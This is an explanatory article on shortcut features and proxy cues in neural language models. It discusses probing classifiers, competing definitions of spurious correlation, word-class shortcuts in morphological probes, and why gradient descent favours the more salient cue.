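# Shortcut Features in Neural Language Models: Proxy Cues, Detection and Tests of Genuine Use

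## What a shortcut feature is

A shortcut feature is a signal that a neural network relies on in place of the property its builders wanted it to capture. The signal works because it usually accompanies that property in the available data, and it fails when one appears without the other. Researchers find shortcut features both in language models, the networks behind chatbots, and in the tools they build to look inside those models.

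A detector of nominative case shows the difficulty. The nominative is the form a word takes as the subject of a verb, such as "he" in "he saw the dog", as opposed to "him" in "the dog saw him". Suppose someone trains a detector to flag nominative words in English text, and it flags nearly all of them. English nouns look the same as subject and as object, so annotators mark nominative case only on pronouns. The guidelines in Universal Dependencies' *Case*, part of a project that labels grammar in many languages, restrict case to some personal pronouns. Every nominative word in the detector's examples was therefore a pronoun, and the detector may have learned to flag pronouns rather than nominative case. A pronoun detector would also catch every nominative word. It would be wrong only on other pronouns, such as "him" and "that", which make up a small enough share of ordinary text that its overall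 accuracy would look fine.

Researchers build such detectors. *What do character-level models learn about morphology?* (2018) describes a classifier that takes a word's encoding from a trained parser (a program that works out sentence structure) and predicts, for example, that the word is nominative. Some researchers also guard against the confusion in advance. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) searched a small Google language model for grammatical features and left out labels that largely duplicated a part of speech.

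Parts of speech such as noun, verb, adjective and pronoun are also called word classes. A morphological feature is a grammatical value marked on a word, such as plural number, past tense or nominative case. For the detector above, nominative case is the target property, the linguistic property it should capture. Being a pronoun is a proxy cue, meaning any other signal that correlates with the target property in the available data. A proxy cue becomes a shortcut feature only when a model or detector relies on it in place of the target property. The available cues depend on the language. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) explains that German articles mark both case and gender, so a carelessly built German detector could track particular articles instead of case.

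A language model is a neural network trained to predict words from the words around them. It processes text in stages called layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every word, called the word's representation at that layer. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text. They may then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from the model's representations without changing the model. The nominative detector is a probe if it reads representations.

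A network's training data are the examples it learns from. Researchers usually test a network on new examples from the same source, but this is a poor way to find shortcuts because the cue and the property go together in those examples too. Shifted test data come from a source where the two go together less often or never.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) introduced "shortcut learning" as a general label in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they argued that many known failures of neural networks were one phenomenon. In their toy example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because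 it had learned location and ignored shape. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut feature as one that helps on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on shifted data. They also acknowledge that people decide which solution counts as the intended one; nothing in the star and moon pictures identifies shape as the right answer.

Older names for the phenomenon include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do simple intellectual tasks but was responding to its handler's involuntary cues. One of the language examples in that 2020 paper is BERT, an early language model from Google, which did better than chance at finding the correct line of argument in a dataset by detecting the word "not". *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the problem in language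 models, mostly fine-tuned ones with under a billion parameters. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the term to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, without further training.

### Which signal, and who uses it

If the nominative detector turns out to detect pronouns, that doesn't show what the underlying language model does. Researchers have to determine separately whether the model uses the proxy cue or the target property when it predicts words, and which of the two the probe trained on the model's representations uses, which gives four possible cases.

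| | Uses the target property | Uses the proxy cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model** | Completes "The teacher thanked ..." with "him" because the missing word is an object | Completes it with "him" because the missing word comes last in the sentence |
| **Probe** | Flags "he" and passes over "him" because only "he" is nominative | Flags "he" because it is a pronoun, and flags "him" as well |

The information a probe uses may or may not match the information the model uses. For example, a model may distinguish subjects from objects correctly while a badly trained probe detects only word class. A probe may also read case correctly from a representation that the model does not use for case.

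In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a model *f* maps a text *x* to a prediction *ŷ* and computes a representation *f*ₗ(*x*) at layer *l*. A probe *g* maps that representation to a guess *ẑ* about some linguistic property *z*. Researchers train *f* once, on its own task, and then train *g* on the vectors that *f* produces. Training *g* never involves *ŷ*. A high score for *g* therefore shows that the representation correlates with *z*, but leaves open whether *f* uses *z* to make its predictions. Belinkov remarks that early probing work largely assumed that it does.

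Sometimes a model clearly uses a signal, but nobody can tell which signal it is. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires choosing a masculine or feminine form. Suppose that in the training data all doctors are male and all male people are doctors, and that one neuron determines whether the output is masculine. On that data, reading the neuron as "doctor" is equivalent to reading it as "male". The difference matters because a neuron for "doctor" would mean that the system assigns gender by profession, while a neuron for "male" would involve no such bias. Only sentences outside the training pattern, such as one about a man who is not a doctor, can distinguish the two readings.

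*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly clean demonstration of a language model using a proxy cue. The cue is the sequence of word classes in a sentence, which the paper calls a syntactic template. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on about 21,600 synthetic statements of fact in which each subject area had its own templates. When they replaced key words with antonyms but kept the template, the largest of the three models still gave the trained answer 93% of the time, the same rate as with synonyms. When they put the same names into a template from another subject area, accuracy on the original wording fell from 94% to 40%, which would not be expected if the model had simply memorised which names go together and ignored the rest of the sentence.

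The best-known example from that work is more extreme. A model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", as it does to "Where is Paris located?". This result isn't typical. In the controlled experiment, prompts filled with random words of the right class produced the trained answer only 13 to 24% of the time, so the template seems to determine the answer mainly when the prompt still reads like a sentence.

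A cue in the data does not guarantee a shortcut in the model, either. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) selected ten surface cues that correlated with a label in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They had a language model edit each cue out while preserving the relation between the two sentences, then checked whether the classifier's probability for that label dropped. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues. RoBERTa, a later model of similar design fine-tuned on the same data, relied on six, so the other four were proxy cues but not shortcut features for RoBERTa. One cue, "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its label by about ten in the data but had no reliable effect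 on either model.

A probe is also a classifier, so it too can rely on shortcut cues. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) gives a formal argument that it is hard to train any classifier, for a main task or for probing, that does not use a spuriously correlated feature.

### When a correlation counts as spurious

The term "spurious" needs a definition. The word "amazing", for example, correlates with positive film reviews, but a model that relies on it is not obviously making a mistake.

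Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that every correlation between a single simple feature and the label in a language understanding task is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) is uniform over the labels for every *i*, where *y* is the label and *x*ᵢ is a single input feature, usually the presence of one word. With two labels, this means that *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5 for every word in the vocabulary.

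Their reason is that meaning comes from the way words combine. "Amazing" can appear under negation, in sarcasm or in a metaphor, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that one word. They write that someone who wants an accurate review classifier should exploit the correlation, but someone who wants to know whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment has to control for it.

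They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. A person draws an example from an unbiased pool. If the example contains feature *x*ᵢ and has label 0, the person rejects it with probability *r*ᵢ and draws again. Among the resulting examples that contain the feature, the share with label 1 is 1/(2 − *r*ᵢ). With no bias, the share is one half. If the person rejects half of the negative reviews (label 0) that contain "amazing", the share rises to two thirds. Collecting more data the same way leaves the share at two thirds but makes the skew easier to detect.

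Detecting it takes a standard test of proportions. If a word occurs *n* times and a fraction *p̂* of its occurrences carry a given label, then

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

where *p*₀ is the uniform share. With two labels and a cut-off of *z* = 5, a word seen 100 times becomes suspect at a share of 75%, and a word seen 10,000 times already at 52.5%. Frequent words with a slight lean are thus as much of a problem as rare words with a strong one. In SNLI, another collection of inference pairs, Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of suspect words, and the highest-scoring ones for the "neutral" label were "for" and "to".

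To test whether models pick up leanings that small, the team fed single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI and compared the 50 most skewed words for each label with the 50 least skewed. The model gave the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most skewed words. The team acknowledges that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the figure may not hold for full sentences.

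Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition groups together very different correlations. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with positive sentiment. Reviewers who dislike pizza are easy to imagine, but reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult are not. Replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

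Eisenstein makes this precise with a toy causal model. A small probabilistic grammar generates reviews, each with a subject, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective. The sentiment label depends causally on the verb and the adjective, but not on the subject. A word is informative if the label distribution changes given that word. This is Gardner's criterion, slightly generalised from a uniform distribution to statistical independence. The label is counterfactually invariant to a word if changing only that word never changes the label. He considers a correlation worth removing when the word is informative but the label is invariant to it.

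Suppose half the reviews are positive and half are negative, and half are about pizza and half about sushi. Reviewers prefer pizza, so 40% of all reviews are positive about pizza, 40% are negative about sushi, 10% are negative about pizza and 10% are positive about sushi. Nine in ten reviewers state their opinion directly ("was delicious", "was disappointing"), and the rest use negation ("was not disappointing" as praise, "was not delicious" as a complaint).

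| Word | Share of positive reviews among those with the word | Does changing the word change the sentiment? | Gardner and colleagues | Eisenstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" | 80% | No | Suspect | Spurious |
| "delicious" | 90% | Yes | Suspect | Legitimate |
| "not" | 50% | Yes | Not suspect | Legitimate |

Under both definitions, "pizza" is a shortcut. The definitions differ on "delicious", which is more informative than "pizza" but which Eisenstein accepts because it is part of what makes the review positive. A word can also be relevant when it is equally common in positive and negative reviews, as in the row for "not". Here "not" carries no information by itself, but deleting it from "was not delicious" turns a complaint into praise.

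For every word in the toy world to pass Gardner's criterion, pizza and sushi would have to be equally popular, and half of all favourable reviews would have to use phrases like "not disappointing". Eisenstein concludes that ordinary language use violates the criterion almost everywhere, even when no one is biased, and that the number of balancing conditions grows with the grammar. He also expects the two kinds of correlation to behave differently on shifted data. A new population of reviewers may well prefer sushi, but "delicious" is unlikely to change its meaning.

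Eisenstein's invariance criterion is harder to apply than Gardner's test, which requires only word counts. Invariance requires a causal model of the task, and Eisenstein doubts that anyone can write a complete one for real language. People have to supply partial knowledge, such as that the actors' names should not affect the sentiment of a film review. He therefore treats informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation, so Gardner's statistic is still useful as a first screen. Neither criterion offers a principled way to separate "not" from "delicious", even though reliance on negation words was among the findings that started this research.

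Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two kinds of spurious feature using two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it would produce the label. The title "Titanic" in a film review is low on both, and should not affect a model's prediction. Negation in an inference task is high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model has to use it in combination with the rest of the sentence. They call both features spurious because neither is sufficient, but the two kinds need different remedies and different tests. Swapping "Titanic" for another film title should not change a good model's prediction, but removing a "not" often should, so a changed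 prediction in that case is not evidence of a shortcut.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran their procedure on two collections of film reviews, which gives some recent evidence on the dispute over words like "amazing". The procedure picked out words strongly correlated with the label, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of these occurred often enough to test. When they edited the words out of the reviews, BERT's predictions barely changed, and none of the thirteen counted as an exploited shortcut. This fits Eisenstein's view that a strong correlation can be harmless, but it doesn't refute Gardner and colleagues. The edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so a model that only counts positive words would also pass if another positive word replaced the one removed. The result also comes from one model and one training run.

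The nominative detector's pronoun cue is more like "not" than "Titanic". In annotated English, replacing "he" with "the teacher" removes the nominative label, so a word must be a pronoun to get that label. Being a pronoun isn't enough, since "him" is also a pronoun but isn't nominative. A detector therefore has to use word class together with other information.

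## Grammatical features found on only one word class

Most languages mark a given grammatical feature on only some word classes. Spanish marks tense on verbs but never on nouns. *UD for Spanish*, the Universal Dependencies guidelines for annotating the language, assigns tense to finite verbs (forms tied to a subject, such as *estudio*, "I study") and to past participles. It assigns degree, the feature that separates "good" from "better", to adjectives and adverbs. It assigns case only to personal pronouns, because Spanish shows a noun's role with prepositions instead of endings.

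Inflection therefore creates proxy cues even in carefully collected data. If only verbs can carry past tense, every positive example for a past-tense detector is a verb, however large and varied the text. Agreement can instead spread a feature across several word classes. Spanish adjectives and determiners take the number of their noun, and verbs take the number of their subject, so the Spanish guidelines allow plural number on seven word classes. A detector that recognised only nouns would miss the plurals on the other six and score lower.

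### The score of a word-class detector

Two proportions affect how well a detector that responds only to word class appears to detect a grammatical feature. Purity, *P*, is the share of words with the feature that belong to the feature's most common word class. Coverage, *C*, is the share of words in that class that have the feature.

Suppose a detector flags every word of the class and nothing else. Its precision is the share of flagged words that really carry the feature. The flagged words are exactly the words of the class, so precision equals *C*. Its recall is the share of feature-carrying words that it flags. It catches the ones inside the class and misses any outside it, so recall equals *P*. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, their harmonic mean:

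F1 = 2*PC* / (*P* + *C*).

Suppose an invented text of 10,000 words has 500 pronouns, 300 of which are nominative, and no other nominative words. All the nominative words are pronouns, so *P* = 1, and 60% of the pronouns are nominative, so *C* = 0.6. A pronoun detector used as a nominative detector then has an F1 score of 2 × 1 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75. It mislabels only 200 of the 10,000 words, which gives it an accuracy of 98%, so accuracy is nearly useless for a feature this rare.

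When *P* = 1, solving the formula for *C* gives *C* = F1 / (2 − F1). A pronoun detector could therefore reach an F1 of 0.96 only if coverage were 0.96 / 1.04, or about 0.92. In the invented text, about 460 of the 500 pronouns would have to be nominative. A detector that scores well above the word-class figure must use information beyond word class, but a score at or below that figure is no evidence that it does.

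A detector meant to find a word class may also respond only to a grammatical feature found on that class. Suppose a detector labelled a pronoun detector responds only to nominative case. In the same text, it flags 300 words, all of them pronouns, and misses the other 200 pronouns. Its precision is now 1 and its recall is 0.6. F1 is symmetric in precision and recall, so the score is again 0.75, although this detector misses "him" instead of wrongly flagging it.

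The share of pronouns marked for case varies a good deal between treebanks (collections of sentences with annotated grammar), even within one language. In Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*, the Spanish treebank AnCora has 25,184 pronouns, of which 12,047 (48%) are marked for case. Only 160 are labelled "nominative" and another 954 "accusative or nominative", which together make up about 4% of all pronouns. The figure for GSD, another Spanish treebank, is 71% marked for case in the same source. A detector that flagged every pronoun as case-marked would therefore score 18 F1 points higher on GSD than on AnCora.

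A feature can also have high coverage but lower purity. The label "pronominal type" sorts words into articles, demonstratives, personal pronouns and so on. According to Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*, practically every determiner in AnCora carries it, but determiners make up only 84,402 of the 110,184 words that do. Most of the rest are pronouns.

| Feature and word class | Purity | Coverage | F1 of a word-class detector |
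|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative on pronouns, invented text | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Nominative on pronouns, AnCora | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Any case on pronouns, AnCora | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Any case on pronouns, GSD | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Pronominal type on determiners, AnCora | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

### Nominative case in multilingual BERT

In the treebanks used in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2021), nominative case appears only on pronouns in Spanish, but on nouns, verbs and adjectives in Turkish. The paper studies multilingual BERT, a 12-layer version of BERT trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Each linear probe predicts dozens of labels at once, including word class, number and case, with a separate yes-or-no answer for each. Shapiro and colleagues trained one probe per language on 800 annotated sentences, then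 a multilingual probe on the combined sentences of six languages.

At the embedding layer, the model has looked up a vector for each word or word fragment but has not yet added any information from the neighbouring words.

| | Afrikaans | Croatian | Finnish | Spanish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language probe, embedding layer | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Single-language probe, layer 6 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
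| Multilingual probe, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Counts from AnCora, the treebank behind the Spanish probe, rule out the pronoun shortcut as an explanation for the Spanish score of 0.96. A pronoun detector would score about 0.08 on AnCora, and one that flagged only pronouns with a case label would score about 0.17. The counts come from the current release, which may differ from the one used in 2021, but coverage would have to be about twenty times higher for a pronoun detector to reach 0.96.

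A narrower proxy cue, the identity of a few pronouns, fits the results much better. In AnCora, only about ten words have nominative labels, including *yo*, *tú*, *él* and *ella*, so a probe that had learned this list would score very well. A probe on the embedding layer has almost no information except the form of the word, yet it already scores 0.96 in Spanish, which supports this explanation. In Croatian, where nouns carry case too, the score rises from 0.56 at the embedding layer to 0.88 at a later layer, once the model has taken in context. In Spanish the score doesn't rise between those two layers, and by layer 12 it has dropped to 0.49.

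The combined Spanish label "accusative or nominative" also does not distinguish between *él* meaning "he" as a subject and *él* meaning "him" after a preposition. So for 954 of the 1,114 words, a probe can match the label perfectly without any information about the pronoun's role in the sentence.

The multilingual probe's drop to 0.14 is harder to explain. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that its training signals conflicted because different languages mark nominative case on different word classes. They infer that multilingual BERT represents nominative case separately in each language and has not linked these representations. As further evidence, they tested the probes on languages that none of the probes had been trained on, such as Arabic and Slovenian. The probes still identified nouns and verbs fairly well, but their F1 for nominative case ranged from 0 to 0.62.

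A shortcut in the probe would produce a similar pattern. The Spanish probe may have learned a handful of Spanish word forms, which would not help it in Arabic. The multilingual probe had to fit one linear rule to all six languages. If the training sentences resembled the rest of the treebank, they contained only about 50 Spanish nominatives but many nominative nouns in Croatian, Finnish and Turkish, so learning the Spanish forms would have improved the probe's overall fit very little. Shapiro and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found hints of memorisation in the single-language probes generally. The gap between words seen and not seen in training was largest for Spanish and Afrikaans, which also had the most training words.

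The two explanations overlap, but Shapiro and colleagues attribute the problem to the model, which on their account has several unconnected encodings of nominative case. Under the shortcut reading, the problem is in the probe, which may never have detected case in Spanish.

Neither explanation fits the other Spanish cases well. Dative and accusative are also confined to pronouns in Spanish and appear on nouns in Croatian and Turkish, yet the multilingual probe scored 0.94 on the Spanish dative (down from 0.99) and 0.81 on the accusative (down from 0.96). A mismatch of word classes alone is therefore not enough to cause a collapse. The nominative's rarity may also matter, since AnCora has about twice as many datives and nearly nine times as many accusatives.

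Another possibility is that the multilingual probe learned something closer to the real property but scored poorly because of the Spanish labels. Croatian, Finnish and Turkish annotators mark nouns as nominative, and Spanish annotators never do. A probe that recognised nominative nouns in general might therefore flag Spanish nouns in subject position, which would all count as errors. If the probe caught every Spanish nominative pronoun, an F1 of 0.14 would mean about twelve false positives for each correct flag. Nominatives make up roughly 0.2% of the words in AnCora, so false positives on about 2.5% of Spanish words would be enough to produce that score. The F1 score cannot distinguish this from a probe that misses the pronouns altogether.

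### Comparing pronouns with pronouns

Testing the trained probe on equal numbers of nominative and non-nominative pronouns, with no other word classes, would settle much of this. Word class would then carry no information, and a detector that flags every pronoun would be right exactly half the time. For the multilingual probe, this restriction would also remove any false alarms on nouns. If its Spanish score recovered, the labels on nouns would explain the 0.14. If the score stayed low, the probe would be unable to pick out Spanish nominatives.

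The test controls only for word class, so a probe that had memorised ten Spanish pronouns would pass it easily. To rule this out, the researcher can leave some pronouns out of training, for instance by training on *yo*, *tú* and *él* and testing on *nosotros* and *ellas*. A stricter version uses the same form in two roles, such as "you" in "you saw the dog" and "the dog saw you", so that memorising words doesn't help. Spanish *él* would also work, but the researcher would first have to replace the combined labels with labels for the pronoun's role.

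Some probing suites include both tasks that a probe can solve with the shortcut and tasks that come close to a within-class test. *Morph Call* (Mikhailov, Serikov and Artemova, 2021) has 46 probing tasks for English, French, German and Russian. One group of tasks asks whether a word carries a feature at all. In the Russian example, *ostanovilis'* ("stopped") carries number and the preposition *cherez* ("in", as in "in a month") does not, so a probe could answer correctly just by telling verbs from prepositions. Another group uses only words that carry the feature and asks which value it has, such as singular or plural. Word class helps much less with these tasks, although it can still help if, say, plurals are more often nouns than verbs.

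The results on the yes-or-no tasks partly support this worry. Mikhailov and colleagues trained simple baselines on character sequences and word fragments, without a language model, and these scored well. The researchers conclude that word fragments alone can reveal whether a feature is present. They balanced the two answers, but this does not solve the problem, because the words that lack number still mostly belong to different classes from the words that have it.

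Testing a feature within one word class does not rule out word endings as a cue. An English plural detector tested only on nouns could still be a detector of final "-s", which would be wrong on "lens" and "children" but right on nearly all other nouns. Because "-s" also marks third-person singular verbs such as "runs", the feature can be tested on verbs too, where a detector of final "-s" would still respond.

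Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, tested word analogies in Wav2Vec, a neural network trained on recorded speech. They first trained a linear map that picks out the part of Wav2Vec's representations most useful for telling spoken words apart. Then they subtracted the vector for "daughter" from the vector for "daughters", added the difference to the vector for "own", and checked how close the result came to the vector for "owns". If the difference represented plural number, the analogy should fail, because "owns" is not a plural.

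Analogies between nouns and verbs worked nearly as well as analogies from noun to noun. Switching word class lowered the correct answer by only about 7 places on average in a ranking of 334,008 spoken words, compared with about 35 places in Wav2Vec's original representations. The difference vector also worked for pairs such as "beside" and "besides", where the final sound is not an inflection. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the map's output follows a regular sound pattern shared across grammatical categories. Someone who tested only nouns could easily have labelled the same vector "plural".

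A probe's failure to transfer across word classes is harder to interpret than its success. A probe trained on nominative pronouns in Croatian might fail on nominative nouns because it learned a list of pronouns. It might also fail because the model represents case differently on pronouns and nouns, as some models seem to do for number on nouns and verbs.

### Screening labels in advance

Lin screened grammatical labels using purity and coverage. Lin collected 1,024 short passages from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, with 128 passages for each of eight word classes. The class of the next word determined each passage's group, and an automatic tagger supplied further labels for the word that the model predicted there. For each grammatical label, Lin found the word class it most often occurred with, and dropped the label if purity and coverage were both above 0.9. Lin also dropped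 labels that were too rare, and labels that overlapped too heavily with another label, meaning that more than 90% of the examples with either label had both.

This rule sensibly avoids counting one discovery twice, but it offers little protection against a word-class shortcut. It keeps a label with perfect purity and coverage of 0.9, although a word-class detector would score 0.95 on that label. It also keeps the nominative label in the invented text, because its coverage is only 0.6, and the Spanish nominative. The rule also checks only one word class at a time. If every verb and every auxiliary carries some label, and verbs make up 80% of the two together, purity is 0.8 and the rule keeps the label, although a detector of "verb or auxiliary" would match it perfectly.

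Three of the labels that Lin kept occur only on verbs: past tense, finite form and infinitive. Lin scored each label with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random word with the label above a random word without it, counting ties as half. Lin compared the words with each label to all the other words in the dataset, including nouns and punctuation marks, not just other verbs.

Suppose a detector gives every verb the same high score and every other word the same low score. If 64 of the 128 verbs are in the past tense, the other 64 make up 6.7% of the 960 words without the label. A past-tense verb ties with those 64 and scores higher than all the other words, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.067/2, or about 0.97. Each label has at least 30 examples, and infinitives cannot be finite or past, so each of the three labels must cover between 30 and 98 of the verbs. The detector's AUROC would therefore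 be between roughly 0.95 and 0.98 for any of them.

The best directions that Lin found in the model scored 0.957 for past tense, 0.988 for finite form and 0.9995 for the infinitive. Verb detection could account for all of the past-tense score and nearly all of the finite-form score, but not the infinitive score. There is some further evidence for a past-tense feature, because the next word was always a past-tense verb in the 20 passages that scored highest on one direction. But TinyStories is written mostly in the past tense, so the direction could equally be responding to places where a finite verb comes next. Scoring past-tense verbs against present-tense ones would address both concerns. Lin describes the results as correlational and did not test whether changing these directions changes the model's predictions.

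### When the cue belongs to the grammar

A cue that appears on only one word class can be legitimate. Spanish nouns have no case endings, so a detector that never flags them as nominative is following the grammar. Knowing that *yo* ("I") is nominative is also part of knowing Spanish, and a learner has to memorize it. The detector makes an error if it flags words as nominative just because they are pronouns, and so flags *me* ("me") along with *yo*. It is also a mistake for a researcher to treat a high score on ten pronouns as evidence that the model has a general representation of subjects.

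Recent work on function words (small grammatical words such as "the", "in", "is" and "because") suggests that language models need cues of this sort to learn grammar. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) found that, in treebanks for 186 languages, function words are few but very frequent, attach to a narrow range of word classes, and tend to stand at the edges of phrases. "The" is a reliable sign that a noun is coming because English grammar puts determiners in noun phrases, not because of an accident of data collection.

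To find out whether these regularities help, Yang and colleagues rewrote English Wikipedia in several ways and trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each version. They tested each model on a matching version of BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing gives 50%. They also trained 5-gram models, which predict each word from the four before it.

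| Training text | GPT-2 | 5-gram model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 72.7% | 55.5% |
| Five function words in all, one per category | 70.9% | 55.4% |
| Function words moved away from phrase edges | 69.7% | 54.5% |
| Function word chosen according to the next word | 67.4% | 56.1% |
| Function words shuffled at random | 67.0% | 53.4% |
| No function words | 60.7% | 54.1% |

The version in which the next word determines the function word is the most useful for telling good cues from bad ones. Each function word is still a highly regular cue, but it goes with a particular neighbouring word instead of a type of phrase. The 5-gram model did slightly better on this text than on ordinary English, while GPT-2 lost more than five points overall and about twelve on subject-verb agreement. So a cue can be very predictive and still be a poor guide to grammar. The function words of ordinary English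 help because they go with types of phrase.

Yang and colleagues also deleted the function words from the test sentences. Every model got worse, and the one trained on ordinary English lost the most. Its drop mostly shows that it had learned to use words that carry grammatical information, not that it relied too heavily on surface cues. Similarly, removing "not" from a review should change a good classifier's prediction.

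The experiment is limited as evidence about case and tense because it covers separate words but not endings, which serve many of the same functions in a language like Turkish, and because the training runs used only English. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that BLiMP cannot rule out surface strategies; the 5-gram model, for example, scored above chance. Their results make it plausible that a model learns grammar partly through cues tied to word class, but they don't show that any particular detector responds to more than the cue.

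## Why training favours the easier cue

Training data often contain both a proxy cue and the target property, and a network could learn to use either. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a slight change to each weight (an adjustable number in the network) would affect the error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A network can therefore learn to use a strong signal before a weaker one that is more reliable.

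### A two-feature example

Logistic regression is about the simplest classifier that gradient descent can train. Suppose it has 100 training examples with labels *y* of plus or minus 1, and each example has two inputs. The proxy cue *x*c has size 3. Its sign matches the label in 95 examples and is opposite in the other 5. The target feature *x*t has size 1, and its sign always matches the label. The model predicts the sign of

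score = *w*c*x*c + *w*t*x*t,

and training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−*y* · score)).

Both weights start at zero, so every example has equal influence on the first step. That step changes each weight by *η*/2 times the average of *y* times the input, where *η* is the step size. The average is 1 for the target feature and (95 × 3 − 5 × 3)/100 = 2.7 for the cue. With *η* = 0.1, the target feature gets a weight of 0.05 and the cue a weight of 0.135. The cue then contributes 3 × 0.135 = 0.405 to the score, 8.1 times as much as the target feature's 0.05.

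The cue's size affects its contribution to the output twice, first in the weight update and again when the weight multiplies the input, so the cue's contribution is 3² × 0.9 = 8.1 times the target feature's. In the 5 conflict examples the two contributions have opposite signs, and the model gets all 5 wrong because the cue's is larger. If both inputs had size 1, the target feature's contribution would be larger from the start.

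Further training corrects the mistake. Each example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. As the model approaches certainty on the 95 easy examples, their effect shrinks, while the 5 conflict examples still have a large effect. After about 50 steps, the two groups' effects on the cue's weight balance, and that weight begins to fall. All 100 examples keep increasing the target feature's weight.

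| Steps | Contribution of the cue | Contribution of the target feature | Conflict examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.05 | Wrong |
| 10 | 1.76 | 0.27 | Wrong |
| 50 | 2.37 | 0.67 | Wrong |
| About 230 | 1.85 | 1.85 | Turning point |
| Very many | 1.47 | Still growing | Right |

If training stopped at step 100, the model would have 95% accuracy but get every conflict example wrong. With further training, the model never stops using the cue completely, but the target feature eventually outweighs it.

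If the cue agrees with the label in all 100 examples, every update changes the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1, so their contributions stay at 9 to 1 however long training lasts. The training error still approaches zero and no training example penalises reliance on the cue, but the model would get any later conflict example wrong.

### Ease and reliability in larger networks

Logistic regression explains the easier cue's early lead, but the lead can last longer than that model predicts. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data with two hidden features. One was right 90% of the time, and the other was less reliable but more available because they had multiplied it by a larger number. Neither feature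 was perfect and the two were correlated, so an ideal classifier would sometimes use both. They therefore measured how much more a network relied on the more available feature than an ideal classifier would.

When the stronger feature was strong enough, networks relied on it more than on the more reliable one. Linear models showed little excess reliance on the stronger feature, but adding a single hidden layer with a common nonlinear function produced it, and more layers increased it. Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference between linear and nonlinear models mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, using several simplifying approximations. So the correction in the logistic regression depends partly on the model being linear, and a deep network may not recover as well from the same data.

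When several features are all perfectly reliable, the outcome can be more lopsided than 9 to 1. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks trained on such data relied only on the simplest feature, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Randomising all the complex features left their outputs unchanged, although the networks could learn those features.

### Extractability and evidence

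Neither experiment used a pretrained language model, which already represents a great deal of grammar before fine-tuning. Probes can read who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy, yet BERT fine-tuned on MNLI treats "the lawyer followed the judge" as entailing "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a model would use a weaker cue when it also represents the target property. They proposed that reliance on the cue depends on how easily the model can extract the target property compared with the cue, and on how often the cue appears without the target property in the fine-tuning data.

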